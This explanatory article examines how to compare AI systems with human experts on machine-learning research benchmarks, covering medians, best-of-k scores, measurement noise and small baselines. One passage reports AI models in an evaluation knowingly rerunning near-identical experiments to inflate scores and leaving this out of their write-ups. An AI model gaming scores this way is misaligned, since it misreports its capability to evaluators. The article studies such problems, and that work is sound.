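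Comparing with the best entry avoids the problem of casual entrants, because adding weak entries doesn't change the top score. Zhang and colleagues do this in MLRC-Bench, where an AI system's score is the share it closes of the gap between the starting solution and the top human entry. In their 2025 tests of models that are now old, the best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model, closed 9.3% of the gap on average across seven research competitions.

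Most of the 9.3% came from one task, predicting rainfall, where the agent closed 43.1% of the gap. It closed an average of 3.7% on the other six tasks, and on two of those its solution was worse than the starting code.

The share of the gap that an AI system closes doesn't show how it would have ranked among the human experts. In the example of ten experts, an AI score of 0.6 closes a third of the gap to the best expert and still beats seven of the ten. In a research competition, a system that closes 9.3% of the gap to the winner could beat most of the other entrants if they barely improved on the starting code, but it would come last if they all finished just behind the winner.

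A comparison with the best expert score also depends on a single entry. If the expert who scored 1.8 had not taken part, the best score would have been 1.0, and the same AI result would have closed 60% of the gap.

### The case for the median

Without that expert, the median would have fallen only from 0.35 to 0.3. If the same expert had instead scored 18, the median would have stayed at 0.35 while the AI system's share of the gap to the best fell to about 3%. This stability is the main argument for using the median on tasks with heavy-tailed scores. A single brilliant entry, lucky guess or person who found a leak in the data has almost no effect on it. The median also takes fewer people to estimate than a 90th percentile does.

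The median also describes a typical member of the group. Half the group scores higher and half scores lower, which isn't true of the mean when scores are heavy-tailed. The median score of people who do a job is close to the right number for a manager who wants to compare an AI system with the typical person doing that job.

### How casual entrants lower it

The obvious objection is that a weak population makes the median easy to beat, and a little arithmetic shows how easy. Suppose a share $c$ of the entrants are casual and all of them score below every serious entrant. A score at percentile $p$ of the whole field, with both numbers written as fractions, is then at percentile

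$$p_{\text{serious}} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

among the serious entrants, as long as $p$ is at least $c$:

| Casual share of the field | Median of the field | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50th among serious entrants | 90th | 99th |
| 30% | 29th | 86th | 98.6th |
| 50% | the weakest serious entrant | 80th | 98th |
| 80% | below all of them | 50th | 95th |

Casual entrants distort the median far more than they distort the high percentiles. If four in five entrants to a large Kaggle competition were casual, a bronze medal would mark the median serious competitor, while a score above the overall median would show only that the AI system had beaten people who weren't really trying. Real fields don't divide so neatly into casual and serious entrants, but the pattern still holds.

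The natural reply is to count only serious entrants. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does something similar outside machine learning research. Ten members of the public tried each of its game-like puzzles. For each level, the benchmark ranks only the people who completed it, by how few actions they needed, and uses the median person as the baseline. If two people share the middle, it uses whoever needed more actions, so if four of the ten finish a level, the baseline is the third-best person. The median finisher can therefore rank fairly high among everyone who tried.

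The filter is hard to choose. If "serious" means scoring above some threshold, researchers are in effect choosing the median, because a higher threshold raises it. It is safer to use criteria that don't depend on the score, such as past medals, relevant work experience or a minimum number of hours, and researchers should fix them before they see how the AI system did. Filters also make studies harder to compare, and *AgentGA* advises caution whenever two papers use different cut-offs or subsets of teams.

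Another option is to choose competitions that attract strong competitors. *KompeteAI* collected recent Kaggle competitions with large prizes and many active participants. None of the agents it tested in 2025 won a medal on them, although the same kinds of agents regularly won medals on MLE-bench. Newer agents may well do better. The stronger competitors are likely only part of the explanation, because the contest rules and the age of the problems also differed.

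### The people above the median

If a few people produce most of the progress, an AI system can outperform the median expert, even in a group of serious experts, without matching any of those few. Ten of the 38 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun account for 90% of the speedup. An AI system that outperformed the median contributor could still rank 15th, among the 28 people who share the remaining 10%. It would have to beat 28 of the 38, or 74%, to rank with the top ten.

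Using a higher percentile partly answers this objection, but a percentile depends only on how many people a system beats. Moving from 15th place to 10th raises it as much as moving from 6th to 1st, even if the top few places are worth more than all the others combined. Researchers can report the median alongside a high percentile and the best score, as *MLEvolve* in effect does with its three rates. Readers can then see whether a system only beats a weak median or also competes with the top people.

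## Comparing with the best of several attempts

The winning score in a Kaggle competition is the best of as many attempts as there were teams. Studies with recruited experts do the same on a smaller scale when two or three people attempt a task and the researchers keep the highest score. The highest score among $k$ attempts is called best-of-k. It means little unless the reader knows $k$, because an extra attempt can raise the best score but never lower it.

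### How the best score rises with the number of attempts

Suppose researchers have ten scores and want to know how high the best of three would usually be. They could draw three of the ten at random many times and average the highest scores, but there is also an exact formula. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and call the $i$-th one $s_{(i)}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ scores out of $n$. The $i$-th score is the highest in a group when the other $k-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ scores below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ groups. The expected best score is therefore

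$$E[\text{best-of-}k] = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)}$$

The formula weights all scores equally when $k = 1$, which gives the mean, and puts all the weight on the highest score when $k = n$.

The ten experts in the running example form 45 pairs. The best expert (1.8) has the higher score in nine of them, the second best (1.0) in eight, the third best (0.7) in seven, and so on. Multiplying each score by its count and adding the results gives 36.1, and dividing by 45 gives an average higher score of 0.80. The six AI runs form 15 pairs, and the same calculation gives 11.6/15, or 0.77.

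| Attempts on each side | Experts' expected best | AI's expected best | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | AI |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Experts |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.86 | Experts |
| 6 | 1.43 | 1.00 | Experts |

The AI leads with one attempt per side and trails with two, although all sixteen scores are the same as before.

The reversal happens because the experts' scores are more spread out. The expected best of two attempts equals the mean plus half the average gap between two attempts. Two experts differ by 0.60 on average and two AI runs by 0.35, so a second attempt adds 0.30 for the experts and only 0.17 for the AI. The difference between these gains is larger than the AI's lead of 0.10.

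Nearly all of this comes from one expert, who scored 1.8. That expert is in 30% of all groups of three and contributes 0.54 of the expected best score of 1.01. For the other nine experts, the expected best score is 0.36 for one attempt, 0.55 for two and 0.68 for three, and the AI scores higher than all three.

When scores have a heavier tail, each further attempt raises the expected best score by more. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the wide lognormal from the earlier table both have a median of 1, but going from one attempt to three raises the expected best from 1 to 1.42 under the bell curve and from 1.65 to 3.13 under the lognormal. An AI system whose runs all score about the same can therefore beat experts on average score but lose to them on best-of-$k$, and this becomes more likely as $k$ grows.

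If attempts are random draws from a reference population, the best of $k$ ranks on average above a share $k/(k+1)$ of that population, whatever units the score uses. This is the 67th percentile for two attempts, the 75th for three and the 91st for ten. The best of three experts is therefore a harder baseline to beat than the median, but it is still well below the top of the field.

### TasteVal's expert baseline

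TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, compares a best-of-k human score with an average AI score. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. The tasks are secret so that future models can't learn them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one that they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the participant picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is the loss that a small model trained on this text reaches on held-out pages.

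The participant, human or AI, describes each experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it, and reports the result and a score on a validation set. The final score comes from a separate test set, and participants never see their results on it. With 24 experts on eight tasks, each task had at least two human attempts and three on average. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline. Each AI model gets six runs per task, and human and AI attempts have the same budget of 40 GPU-hours each.

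Jaffe and Sherburn then compare the AI with the baseline in two ways. One is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the baseline needs to reach a score divided by the time the AI needs. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so both times are measured to the final score of the weaker attempt. If the baseline ends at 1.0 after 40 hours and an AI run reaches 1.0 after 16, the run's multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If another run ends at 0.6 after 40 hours and the baseline reached 0.6 after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean of its runs' multipliers, first within each task and then across tasks. For these two runs it would be 0.79, which is below 1 because the model was slower by a larger factor in the second run than it was faster in the first.

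The performance multiplier is the final normalised score, on the scale where the best expert gets 1, and does not account for computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn average it over the runs of a task, counting negative scores as 0, then take the geometric mean across tasks.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
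| Opus 5.0, made to think longer | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 (1.08–1.61) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Only the first two rows have intervals entirely above 1. These intervals reflect variation among tasks and AI runs, but not which experts happened to take part. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight tasks. When every model and the experts are scored on the other seven, its compute multiplier is 2.25. Opus 4.8 ends about level with the best expert on average but takes longer to get there, so whether it matches the experts depends on the column.

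The two multipliers also measure different things. Once an AI run passes the baseline's final score, further improvement doesn't raise its compute multiplier, which depends only on how quickly the run reached that score. A run that finished at 3.0 would get the same compute multiplier as one that finished at 1.1 if both reached 1.0 at the same hour. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the runs of Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units, using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and humans. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, which is one reason to trust the general trend more than any single multiplier, as they do.

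### Average AI runs against the best of three people

TasteVal counts all of the AI's runs, including the bad ones, but only the best human attempt on each task, which favors the humans. In the ten-expert example, dividing the AI mean of 0.60 by the experts' expected best-of-3 of 1.01 gives 0.59, even though the AI mean is 20% above the expert mean. A model with a TasteVal multiplier somewhat below 1 could therefore still beat the typical expert. Opus 5.5's multiplier is above 1 despite this disadvantage, which strengthens the case that it outperforms the typical person in TasteVal's human group.

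For the compute multiplier, the baseline can even be better than any one expert. At each score, Jaffe and Sherburn take the computing time of whichever expert reached it first. Suppose one expert reached 0.5 after 5 hours and got stuck at 0.7, and another reached 0.5 after 15 hours and finished at 1.0. The baseline then reaches 0.5 after 5 hours and finishes at 1.0, which neither expert did.

The choice of human score affects the date at which models reach parity more for final scores than for computing time, at least while current trends last. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. In the ten-expert example, the expected best-of-3 is twice the mean. If the same were true in TasteVal, switching from the best expert to the mean would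 bring forward parity in final score by more than a year. A factor of two in computing time would move the parity date by only about three months.

There are also reasons to think the experts could have done better. TasteVal uses an AI monitor that rejects experiment descriptions if, for example, they leave important details unspecified. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per attempt in the expert baseline, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the experts, rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten, which suggests that people were still learning to use the system. Jaffe and Sherburn don't see this as clear evidence of a handicap, because rejected experiments used no GPU time. No expert ran out of elapsed time either. Still, the experts must have spent some of their effort getting descriptions accepted.

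The experts could also see their score on the validation set, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, and its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. No human attempted these versions, so the 0.54 compares an AI without a visible score with people who had one, and is a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts under the same conditions.

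Best-of-3 over 40 GPU-hours also leaves out the rare successes that make research output so unequal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify final solutions by how much they added to published methods. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% changed a component. None introduced a new component, and neither did any of the 540 AI solutions in the sample. Opus 5.5 therefore beat the best of a few people who were competently recombining existing methods, and the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with a researcher when they invent something.

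### How many AI runs would be a fair match

The simplest way to fix the mismatch is to give both sides the same number of attempts, which on most tasks would mean comparing the best of three AI runs with the best of three experts. Six runs per task are enough for this, because the formula works for any $k$ up to the number of scores. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate best-of-1, best-of-2 and best-of-3 for several models on six tasks to study how extra spending affects results. They keep the run with the best validation score and report its result on the test set.

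Matching the AI's budget to the experts' would allow it many more runs. An expert attempt costs \$9,123 and an Opus 5.5 run costs \$282, so one expert attempt costs as much as 32 runs, and the three attempts behind a typical baseline cost as much as 97. Equal spending is the relevant standard for some claims but not others, and it would favor the AI more than the published comparison does.

Six runs are too few to show how good the best of 32 would be. The formula only works up to $k = 6$, and going further requires an assumption about the tail of the AI's scores, where six runs provide little information. If the runs were independent, the best of 32 would on average be at the 97th percentile of that model's own runs. This could be a large improvement or almost none, depending on how much the runs differ.

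Three experts also differ in their training and favorite methods, whereas 32 runs start from the same model and instructions. If every run tries the same idea, the best of the 32 is only the best execution of that idea.

The money could also pay for more thinking within a run. In the table above, "made to think longer" refers to a version of Opus 5.0 that must write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finishes first. On six tasks, it used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no benefit.

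### Large gaps between AI runs

AI runs can also vary a lot, in which case reporting only the best run can overstate how well the AI usually does. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) report both the average and the best of three runs in *ResearchGym*. They took five papers from 2025 machine learning conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long surpassed, had 12 hours and \$10 of model usage to invent something better than the older methods.

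Their scores are the agent's result divided by the paper's published result, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the paper. The last column below shows the result of the strongest older method, which the agent had from the start, divided by the same published result.

| Task | Mean of three runs | Best of three runs | Strongest older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
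| Splitting materials science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions on time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The agent's best-of-three score is 76% of the published result, almost twice its mean score of 39%. Both figures describe the same 15 runs. Garikaparthi and colleagues also report that only one of those runs beat the strongest older method, which is more informative than either percentage.

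The 0.94 in the first row shows how a best-of-k score can mislead when the scale is generous. Here 0 means an accuracy of zero rather than the accuracy of a weak starting solution, so an agent gets most of the way to 1 just by producing a working program. The agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the older method and 88.0% for the published method. If the older method were at 0 and the published one at 1, the best run would score about −5.

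Even the one success was partial, because the winning run beat the published result on only one of the time series task's two versions of the main metric. It scored 0.589 on the first, compared with the published 0.463. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the published 0.602 and the older method's 0.573. The 1.07 is the average of the run's two ratios to the published scores, about 1.27 and 0.87.

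Much of the gain from picking the best run came from avoiding failures. In the materials task, two of the three runs produced no valid result and counted as zero, so the best score is exactly three times the mean. In the image task, one run failed and the other two scored about 0.92 and 0.96. This kind of gain shrinks quickly as the number of attempts grows. If a third of runs fail, 96% of groups of three include at least one that works, and more attempts then help only if some runs are exceptionally good. By contrast, most of the experts' gain in the running example came from one exceptional score.

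*ResearchGym* also contains evidence that further runs would have added little. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the first task, and all of them combined a small trainable add-on to the model with a penalty for changing weights that earlier classes relied on. The agent gave these methods different names, but they were nearly interchangeable. Continuing the best run on each task for another 12 hours and \$10 didn't improve the results.

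The human score in *ResearchGym* is a best-of-k score with an unknown $k$. Garikaparthi and colleagues started from 1,387 papers that conferences had selected as highlights, and took the result each paper reported. A paper's authors may have tried many ideas before the one they published, and other researchers may have worked on the same problem and published nothing. The published result is the best of all these attempts, so a single AI run that scores below it could still beat a typical researcher's first try.

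Some human scores are quoted without a $k$. PaperBench, an OpenAI test from 2025, asks AI systems to reproduce 20 papers from a machine learning conference without the papers' original code. Inc. Russia reported that eight doctoral students from leading universities reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and that the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. If the 41.4% is an average over the students' attempts, it should be compared with an average over AI runs. If it is the best of several attempts per paper, part of the twofold gap could come from the number of attempts. Those AI scores are now far out of date, but anyone comparing newer models with the 41.4% still needs to know which it is.

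### When the best score is partly noise

So far, each score has been treated as the true quality of a solution. In practice, training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and

$$\text{measured score} = \text{true quality} + \text{noise}$$

The solution with the highest measured score tends to be one that benefited from noise. Suppose a training program takes 90 seconds, and single timings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. An agent tries 100 changes that don't affect the speed, times each one once and keeps the fastest. If the timings follow a bell curve, the fastest of the 100 will be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen change will therefore appear to save about 1.25 seconds, or 1.4%, but its expected saving when timed again is zero.

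The bias is smaller when the solutions differ in true quality. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of the winner's apparent lead is real and half is noise. Both halves grow as the number of solutions $k$ increases.

This explains why the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in the NanoGPT runs mentioned earlier vanished when METR timed their final programs again. Their apparent progress had come from recording the best time so far. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept significant gains under the same check. Without the second timing, all four models would have seemed able to speed up the training.

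AI agents sometimes knowingly exploit noise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI. Two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models after their initial training. Epoch compared the gains with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Both models struggled, then reran nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

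Owen and Bye excluded the gains that came from these reruns. They found no real improvement in Fable 5's method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gains on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When they counted only the legitimate part and compared at similar elapsed times, the figure fell to 15%. The published method is again a single successful human result, so the 15% doesn't measure how the models compare with a typical researcher with the same budget.

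Making several attempts and using the best one is common and legitimate. But the reruns in InnovationEval hardly changed the method, so choosing the best one mostly selected for luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them, so a reader couldn't have corrected for them.

The remedy is to choose the winner with one measurement and report another. Jaffe and Sherburn do this for AI runs, choosing by validation score and reporting the test score. They don't do it for their expert baseline, which is the least computing time any expert needed to reach a given test score. This makes the baseline look better than it is, which again favors the humans. The effect is probably small, since they designed the tasks to have little scoring noise and chose among only about three people.

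Repeating the measurement many times also helps, because averaging $m$ measurements divides the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a write-up of AI attempts to speed up the training of an image classifier, reports scores from 200 runs of each solution. That makes the noise about 14 times smaller than in a single run. With that many runs, the best of 100 useless changes to the 90-second program would appear to save less than a tenth of a second.

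Retesting a solution doesn't show whether the person or AI system that produced it could do equally well a second time. If the expert who scored 1.8 had a lucky idea, the solution will still score 1.8 on a retest, because the idea works.

People who know about noise can also avoid pursuing improvements that are only noise during an attempt. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

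## Comparing with one baseliner or a handful

On a typical TasteVal task, the expert baseline is the best of three people's results. Many other baselines are about as small. AppSci-Bench has two human attempts per task. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, on AI's role in the company's own research, includes a comparison with two researchers. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, timed people on problems from 12 families of benchmarks. Their 733 attempts come from 31 participation records. The number of people may be below 31, because the records are in two sets with no shared identifiers and the same person could appear in both.

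Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines (115 in the conference proceedings version) using a checklist that researchers can also use to report their own. One weakness they found was poor documentation, which does more harm when a baseline is small. If a baseline included only two people, readers can allow for that only if the paper reports the number.

### What a few random experts can show

Suppose researchers draw $n$ experts at random from the reference population. Each has a 90% chance of being outside the top tenth, so the chance that at least one is in it is

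$$1 - 0.9^n$$

The median lies between the lowest and highest of the $n$ scores unless everyone is above it or everyone is below it. The chance that the scores enclose the median is therefore

$$1 - 2(0.5)^n$$

| Experts | Chance that one is in the top tenth | Chance that their scores enclose the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 6 | 47% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.8% |
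| 22 | 90% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are the same whether scores follow a bell curve or a heavy-tailed distribution. Six people's scores are usually enough to bracket the typical expert's score, though the range may be wide. Finding out what the top tenth can do takes many more people.

In the running example, the AI's mean score of 0.6 is higher than seven of the ten experts' scores, so it would beat one expert recruited at random 70% of the time. It would beat the better of two experts 47% of the time and the best of three 29% of the time. The AI is ahead more often when compared with the mean of two experts rather than the better of the two, but this comparison is still unreliable. Although the AI is ahead of the mean of all ten experts, it is ahead of the mean in only 30 of the 45 possible pairs, level in two and behind in 13.

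Beating every participant is weak evidence of an AI system's rank when there are only a few participants. A system that outscores a share $p$ of the population beats all of $n$ random experts with probability $p^n$. A system exactly at the median therefore beats two out of two 25% of the time, three out of three 12.5% of the time, and five out of five only 3% of the time. If we want this probability to be below 5%, a study needs about five people before beating all of them is good evidence that the system is above the median. The same standard for the 90th percentile requires beating 29 out of 29.

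All of this assumes random recruitment, which hardly ever happens. The participants in *Think Fast* came from the researchers' professional networks. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts are probably stronger than the average machine learning researcher, given where they had worked. But the very best people may be too busy to spend a week or more on someone else's benchmark. Recruiting more people from the same pool reduces the role of luck but doesn't make the pool more representative.

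### Uncertainty about the best of a few

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a result. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, with replacement, so some values repeat and others drop out. Then they recalculate the result. They repeat both steps about a thousand times, and the spread of the recalculated results estimates how much the result would vary with fresh data.

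The bootstrap works well for the mean of a large sample, but badly for the maximum of a small one. Suppose three experts score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. There are 27 equally likely ways to redraw three scores from these. The maximum is 1.0 in 19 of them, 0.5 in seven and 0.2 in one. It is never above 1.0 because the bootstrap only reuses observed scores. But if these three experts came from the group of ten in the running example, 30% of random draws of three from that group would include the expert who scored 1.8. The bootstrap interval doesn't account for the possibility of a better expert, which matters most when an AI system appears to have beaten the best human.

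A larger sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because the highest score in a bootstrap resample equals the highest observed score 70% of the time with three people and still about 63% of the time with hundreds.

A study can give a valid interval for the best person's rank instead of their score. The chance that the best of $n$ random experts is below percentile $u$ (written as a fraction) is $u^n$. With 95% probability, the best of three is between the 29th and 99th percentiles of the population. For two people the range starts at the 16th percentile, and for 24 people at the 86th. An AI that beats the best of three experts may have beaten someone exceptional or someone below average.

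Jaffe and Sherburn use a two-level bootstrap for TasteVal that resamples the tasks, then the AI runs within each task, while holding the human results fixed. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 around Opus 5.5's compute multiplier therefore describes how the model compares with these particular experts.

The interval still indirectly reflects some of the luck of recruitment, because each expert attempted only one task. If an unusually strong expert attempted one of the tasks, the models' multipliers on that task would be lower, and redrawing the tasks would pick up the extra variation. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude and that these differences account for most of the uncertainty. Part of that variation could come from the experts. The interval can't reflect anything that shifts all eight baselines in the same direction, such as a pool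 of experts stronger or weaker than the field overall.

Redrawing the experts as well would not have fixed this. With three people on a task, the best one would be missing from 30% of the draws, so the baseline could fall but never rise, which would favor the AI. Keeping the human results fixed is defensible, as long as readers know what the interval leaves out. Removing the best expert on each task and recomputing the multipliers would show how much the baseline depends on one person, but not what a better expert would have done.

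### Two attempts per task, listed separately

*AppSci-Bench* has even fewer people per task than TasteVal but makes good use of them, because it lists both human attempts. Each task is to build an AI agent for a business, and a score of 1 means that the finished agent does everything right. The AI column is the mean of three successful builds by Claude Opus 4.8:

| Agent to build | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI mean |
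|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide decks | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The AI beats the higher of the two human scores on one task, their mean on three tasks, and the lower score on four tasks. The average human score is 0.58, only slightly above the AI's.

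The separate scores also give a rough idea of how much the human mean depends on who was recruited. Two scores are too few to estimate the spread on a single task well. Both people got 0.99 on invoice checking, while their scores on the next task differ by 0.29. But the tasks can be combined. Two scores that differ by $d$ give a variance estimate of $d^2/2$, and averaging this over the seven tasks and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.13. The mean of two people's scores then has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.09. On four of the seven tasks, the AI is within 0.06 of the human mean, so a different pair of people could easily have changed the winner.

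Averaging over all seven tasks reduces the standard error to about 0.035 if different people attempted different tasks. If the same people did several tasks, their strengths and weaknesses wouldn't cancel out as well. The human lead of 0.04 is about the same size as this error, which doesn't include variation between the AI's builds. That variation was very large on invoice checking, so we can't tell from these data whether Opus 4.8 is as good as this group of people.

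Listing attempts separately can also help explain why people's scores differ. In *AppSci-Bench*, participants have to question a simulated business user to find out what the agent should do, and the paper reports the share of requirements each attempt uncovered. On customer call records, the higher scorer uncovered 60% and the other person 33%. On bank customer service, the shares were 92% and 46%. Careful questioning may explain some of the score gap on these tasks, but not on compliance review, where both people uncovered every requirement and still scored 0.66 and 0.43.

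The baseline has two limits that adding participants wouldn't remove. The participants could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the model they were compared with, so the comparison is between that model alone and a person working with it. Opus 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's main measure, so the human scores don't show how people compare with the strongest system in the study.

### Human scores that nobody measured

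Some comparisons involve no human attempt, mainly because of the cost, which rises with the length of the task. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, requires a human working time for every task. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 before. For tasks without reliable times, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses expert estimates or the time somebody took while testing that the task worked.

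The expansion narrowed the intervals, with the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, even though the share of long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%. Both can happen together because METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of tasks, tasks and AI runs. As with TasteVal, such an interval partly reflects errors that vary randomly from task to task, but not errors in the same direction. If people needed half as long as METR assumed for all the long tasks, the horizons of the strongest models would be too high by up to a factor of two, and the intervals would not reflect this. METR believes its human times are probably too long for experts, since its baseliners know less about a task than professionals know about their own work.

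WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, compares AI with a hypothetical person. Its creator couldn't afford to pay people, so he asked four AI models to estimate how long a median AI researcher without AI help would take to reach various scores. The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing them, he made his own estimates for three tasks, which were about a third as long as the models' for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest.

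Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, based on the AI models' estimates of human times. Rescaling to match the creator's estimates makes the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter, which would make this one 5 to 13 hours. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months. If the human times are all off by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. Estimated human times can therefore be good enough to measure how fast AI is improving even when they are too rough to show whether it has reached human level. This doesn't hold if the error grows with the difficulty of the task, as the creator's three estimates suggest it does.

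An estimate is more useful if readers know where it came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who report no human baseline to explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and how they obtained any expert judgments they used instead.

Anthropic gives a similar human reference for a test in which its models speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. That is a range of times for one speedup, so it doesn't show how much researchers differ or what speedup one could reach in a week.

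A rough reference may still be enough here because the gap is so large. Suppose the median expert achieves a 4-fold speedup in a working day, and experts' speedups follow the wide lognormal from the earlier table. A 52-fold speedup would then beat 99.5% of experts. If the median is really 12-fold, a 52-fold speedup would still beat 93%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Mythos Preview outperforms a typical skilled person who has a day for this task. Anthropic's stronger description of this progress as going from "super helpful to superhuman" is less safe. With a 4-fold median, one expert in a thousand would reach about 88-fold, if the code can be made that fast, and people with more time might do better still.

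Anthropic's comparison with two researchers has a measured human result, but the AI agents worked many more hours in total. The task was to train a strong AI model using supervision from a weaker one, and to recover as much as possible of the performance lost by not training on correct answers. The two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be 80 hours of work between them if they worked 40-hour weeks. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours. If the researchers worked as a team, the human baseline is also only one attempt. The difference is large enough to be impressive anyway, but we can't tell how much of it would remain if the researchers had ten times as long or if other researchers had tried.

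### Is a small baseline better than none?

The obvious argument for small baselines is that experts are expensive. In TasteVal, the median human attempt took 67 hours, and at \$9,123 each the 24 attempts cost about \$219,000. Doubling the number of experts from three to six per task would cost another \$219,000 and raise the chance that the range of their scores on a task includes the median expert score from 75% to 97%. It would cost about \$1.6 million to have 22 experts on each of the eight tasks, which would give each task a 90% chance of including someone from the top tenth. A small team can't pay that, so requiring it would prevent the benchmark from being made.

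The first few attempts are also the most useful. A single competent attempt shows that a person can make progress on the task within the budget, and it often reveals mistakes in the instructions or the scoring. It gives a rough idea of a good score too, which is enough for a comparison when the AI is far ahead or far behind.

The case for a small baseline is weakest when the AI and human scores are close. Opus 5.5's final scores are 1.14 times the expert baseline's, a lead that a slightly better expert on a few tasks could erase. A small baseline can then be worse than none, if people who would have been cautious without a human score start repeating that AI "beats human experts". Cost is a good reason to recruit only two or three people, but not to leave that number out of the headline.

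### Cheap improvements

The easiest improvement is to publish every human score, as *AppSci-Bench* does. This takes almost no extra work once the attempts are finished. Researchers who keep their tasks secret can do it too, because a list of normalised scores reveals nothing about the tasks. Readers could then calculate the median, the mean and the expected best of any number of attempts.

Having each person make more than one attempt helps to separate skill from luck, and it needn't cost more. Instead of having 24 people attempt one task each, researchers could have 12 people attempt two different tasks each. They would pay for the same number of hours and get the same number of scores per task, but the scores would come from half as many people.

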